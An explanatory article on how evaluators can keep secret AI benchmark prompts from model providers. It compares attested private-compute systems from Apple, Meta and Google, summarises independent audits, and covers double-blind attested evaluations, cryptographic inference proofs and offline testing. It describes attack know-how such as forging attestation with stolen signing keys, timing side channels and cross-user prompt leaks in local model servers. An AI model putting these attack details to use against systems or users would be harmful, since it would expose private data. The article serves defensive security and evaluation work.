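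Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles tasks that are too large for the AI models on its phones and computers. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox*, an analysis of the system, explains that the user's device checks the server's attestation and confirms that the server's software is in a public log before sending the key that decrypts a request. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of this work would move to Google Cloud, on Intel and Nvidia chips. Apple still approves all the software and keeps a hardware ledger, similar to a public log, that cannot be altered without detection.

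That move began in June 2026, and Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) points out that the move also requires users to trust more manufacturers and more firmware.

| | Meta, Private Processing | Google, Private AI Compute | Apple, Private Cloud Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | AMD processors and Nvidia chips | AMD processors and Google's TPUs | Apple chips; since June 2026 also Intel and Nvidia chips in Google Cloud |
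| Who checks the attestation | The WhatsApp app | Google's internal service | The user's device |
| What outsiders can inspect | Programs, but not models or system prompts | Hashes of the programs | Software images and some source code |
| Main reservation of reviewers | Outsiders can't rebuild the software from source | Google as a whole could still take the data | Outsiders can't rebuild the software from source |

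### What independent reviewers found

Trail of Bits audited Meta's system and found 28 problems, eight of them high-severity. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes how some of them would have defeated attestation. Meta's machines loaded some configuration files after the processor had measured the software. A malicious employee could have used a setting in those files to load extra code, such as a program that copied every message to another server, and the attestation report would still have looked valid.

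The reports also contained no random number from the user's phone, so an attacker who broke into one protected machine once could have saved its report and keys and used them indefinitely to pass off an ordinary server as a protected one. Meta fixed both problems before launch. In all, it fixed 16 of the 28 issues, partly fixed four, two of them high-severity, and chose not to fix eight minor ones.

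NCC Group's main conclusion about Google's system, reported by Anderson and colleagues, is that it offers strong protection against a rogue administrator but none against a decision by Google as a whole to read the data. Google could make its internal service approve a modified server that copies user data elsewhere. They regard some power of this kind as unavoidable, because whoever designs the chips can always build in a way to extract data. An evaluator who wants to keep a benchmark from Google itself therefore has something closer to a promise with good internal controls than to independent proof.

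In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered Apple's software without the company's help. They confirmed that iPhones and Macs use the published protocol, but found that Apple's servers skipped some of the documented checks. For example, the researchers could use a "one-time" access token two to five times. These flaws mainly affect who can use the service and whether someone could link a user's requests to each other. Apple clarified its documentation but didn't change the checks.

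The team also built its own chat program for Apple's model and ran standard benchmarks on it between December 2025 and March 2026. They report that answers didn't depend on earlier requests. This is useful independent evidence of inward isolation, but it has the same limits as any other outside test that finds no problem. They also stress that no cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete a request. Deletion depends on the server's software, so it matters that outsiders can't rebuild that software from source.

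### What attestation leaves open

An attestation report identifies a program but doesn't show how the program behaves. A log entry proves only that the provider published a version, so a version with a serious flaw will have a valid entry too. Researchers may find the flaw later, but by then the evaluator's prompts may already have leaked.

The evaluator also has to trust the app that checks the attestation. Meta writes WhatsApp, and a modified version could send a copy of a prompt elsewhere before encrypting it. Trail of Bits reviewed the relevant parts of the iPhone and Android apps, but an evaluator has no simple way to confirm that the app on their phone matches the audited code.

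Another weakness is side channels, which are indirect signs of what a machine is doing, such as the time it takes, the size of its encrypted replies or its use of shared processor memory. AMD does not promise protection against some side-channel attacks. Anderson and colleagues found that timing in Google's system could, under some conditions, reveal which user had sent a request, though they considered this hard to exploit.

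Physical attacks matter more here than in most uses of cloud computing, because the company that the evaluator wants to exclude owns the building. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that places an inexpensive device between a server's processor and its memory. They recorded the encrypted traffic and recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD machines, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports. Anyone with a signing key can make an unprotected computer look protected. Trail of Bits notes that AMD's technology doesn't fully protect against advanced physical attacks.

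Meta now publishes the identities of the machines it has authorised, which should stop an attacker from using a key stolen from some other AMD server, but doesn't prevent an attack on one of Meta's own machines. Meta acknowledges that the Nvidia chips it uses don't encrypt their memory or the connections between chips that work together, though it considers both hard to tap.

Anyone who relies on attestation must trust the chip manufacturer. If AMD or Intel lost control of its certification keys, or secretly helped a provider, false reports would pass every check. Meta considers such collusion beyond what its system can handle.

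Finally, the protection ends when data leaves the machine. When Meta's model searches for current information, it writes a query from the user's prompt and the conversation. The protected machine sends this query unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search engine. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, but the query can still reveal a secret test question. Each prompt can produce up to five queries of 100 characters, and many benchmark questions are short enough to fit in full within that 500-character total. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) confirms that users of Incognito Chat can turn search off, and an evaluator with secret prompts should do so before starting.

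### The case for these systems and the problem of missing logs

Meta's design aims to ensure that any attempt to weaken the protection either stops the phone from sending data or leaves public evidence, not to make every attack impossible. This would make secretly copying data riskier than it is with an ordinary chatbot, because if a company has to publish a hash of the software that does the copying, researchers have a chance to catch it.

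In a separate, more cautious review of WhatsApp's message summaries, NCC Group (2025) found no way around Meta's limits on data use. But it warned that the guarantees depend mainly on fairly new AMD and Nvidia technologies with "imperfect track records". It also thought full transparency would require Meta to open all of its files and programs to inspection.

Other critics worry that the protection, if it works, will erase evidence of harm. MacRumors' *Meta AI App Gets 'Incognito Chat' as OpenAI Faces Lawsuits* points out that families who sued OpenAI over deaths linked to ChatGPT relied on stored conversations. In one case, a teenager had asked whether it was safe to take two drugs together, and died after receiving a wrong answer. If a similar exchange happened in Incognito Chat, Meta would have no log, and the phone would delete the conversation when the user left it. The family would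 have far less evidence, and Meta couldn't study the failure.

Meta replies that Incognito Chat has safety guardrails and refuses harmful requests. Its system can run safety classifiers inside the protected machine, but its engineers have deliberately prevented the company from seeing the results. A classifier can help block a reply, but nobody at Meta can review the chat or notice that one person has asked for the same dangerous instructions in many sessions. Attestation doesn't resolve this conflict between privacy and monitoring for misuse, because Meta's lack of access protects a user planning harm as well as a secret benchmark.

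Evaluators have to save their own transcripts for the same reason. If Incognito Chat gives a dangerous answer and the evaluator closes the session without copying it, neither the evaluator nor Meta can recover the exchange.

### Attested evaluations

A laboratory and an evaluator can also set up a protected machine for a single test. Trask and colleagues call this double-blind evaluation, because the laboratory doesn't see the prompts and the evaluator doesn't see the weights. One party starts the machine, and both check its attestation. The laboratory then uploads the encrypted model and the evaluator uploads the encrypted prompts. Each party approves the other's code before anything runs. The machine releases the results to the agreed recipients, then shuts down.

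The code can also contain trade secrets, which makes approval harder. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party hide parts of its code if software in the protected machine confirms that those parts use only operations from an agreed list. The list would include multiplying two tables of numbers but not opening a network connection.

An early trial in 2024 with the UK's AI safety institute and Anthropic used five rows of data and GPT-2, a small model that had long been public. For the 2026 pilot, Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed commercial model. AVERI tested it on prompts from the private reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the answers, and its own staff graded them. Singapore's institute ran a second test with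 its own private prompts.

The pilot fell short of the full design in several ways. AVERI couldn't inspect everything that ran, because replacing all of Google's proprietary code with open code would have taken too much work, but it accepted the set-up. Outsiders couldn't independently rebuild the machine's operating system. Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, and Google also owned the model and ran the cloud. Google therefore controlled much of the evidence that AVERI's prompts were hidden from it.

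Even so, the pilot protected the prompts much better than an ordinary API test, where the provider receives them as readable text. A leak in the pilot would have required a flaw or a deliberate act. The method also helps with inward isolation, because the evaluator supplies the prompts to a machine with no user accounts.

The extra computation is a minor obstacle. Trask and colleagues put the overhead at less than 5%, a figure from Nvidia's 2023 description of the chips. Legal agreements, code review and coordination took more effort. Scale is also a problem because the pilot ran on a single Nvidia H100, while the largest models have trillions of parameters and would need many protected machines working together.

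### Cryptographic proofs of inference

Researchers are also developing mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, the provider sends a proof that running those weights on a stated input gives that output. The evaluator can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights.

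Such a proof would show that the provider hadn't swapped in a cheaper or safer model during the test. If the stated input includes everything the model read, and the evaluator can see all of it, the proof would also show that no hidden memory or custom instruction affected the answer, which is part of inward isolation. If the provider keeps the system prompt secret, the proof can't rule out account context in the hidden part.

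A proof of this kind is not evidence of outward isolation, because the provider has to read the prompt to run the model and can keep a copy without affecting the calculation or the proof.

Generating these proofs also takes far too long for routine use on large models. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. At that rate, a test with 1,000 questions would take about ten days of computing. A model with a trillion parameters is more than 75 times larger than that one.

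Keeping the prompt from the provider would require a different technique. One is fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted. Another splits the work among several companies so that none of them sees the whole prompt. Anderson and colleagues consider both impractical for the foreseeable future. These techniques can handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

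### Running the model offline

Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by running an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, on a computer they control. They download the weights and the software, check the hashes, and disconnect the computer from every network. No software on the computer can then send the prompts anywhere, but a program could save them and send them later, so the evaluator should erase the disk before reconnecting.

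Inward isolation also becomes much easier to establish. The evaluator can see the whole text the model receives, including any system prompt. They can save a copy of the computer's state before the first trial and restore it before each later one, so that nothing carries over. The model should also give identical answers to identical prompts at temperature zero, if it handles one request at a time on the same hardware and software. A single difference is then worth investigating, whereas on a busy commercial server it would mean almost nothing.

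These advantages depend on how the evaluator sets up the computer. A team that installs an open model on a shared server becomes a provider to its own members, and its software can leak one member's data to another. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama tested this with four open models in *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026). They found that in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running such models, one logged-in user could restore another user's saved conversation. The attack worked in all 200 trials.

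A second leak came from the shared prompt cache. Response times clearly revealed cache hits in every model tested, even over a real long-distance internet connection.

Prompts also stayed in the server's memory after the model had answered. Ibrahim and colleagues ran sessions for 12 users in turn, then searched the memory and found 110 copies of text from 11 of them. The server's software had duplicated each prompt several times while preparing it for the model and hadn't erased the copies. A patch that wiped some of them reduced the total to 78, but text from 11 users remained. Some desktop programs for running models also saved prompts to disk as readable text.

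Many of these servers are open to the internet. On 4 July 2026, the researchers counted 32,723 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, another popular program for local models. An evaluator should therefore give each project its own server, turn off saved conversations and shared caching, and restart the software between sessions. Restoring a copy of the clean machine takes care of most of these steps, provided nobody else can connect to it.

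Large open models need more hardware than many evaluators own. Renting it means relying on an outside operator again, although the evaluator can choose a protected machine and check its attestation directly.

Closed models can't be tested offline because their developers don't release the weights. Google, for instance, publishes the weights of its Gemma models but not of Gemini, and a result for one may not hold for the other. An evaluator who needs to keep prompts from a closed model's developer must either persuade that developer to take part in an attested evaluation or accept the risk of sending the prompts.
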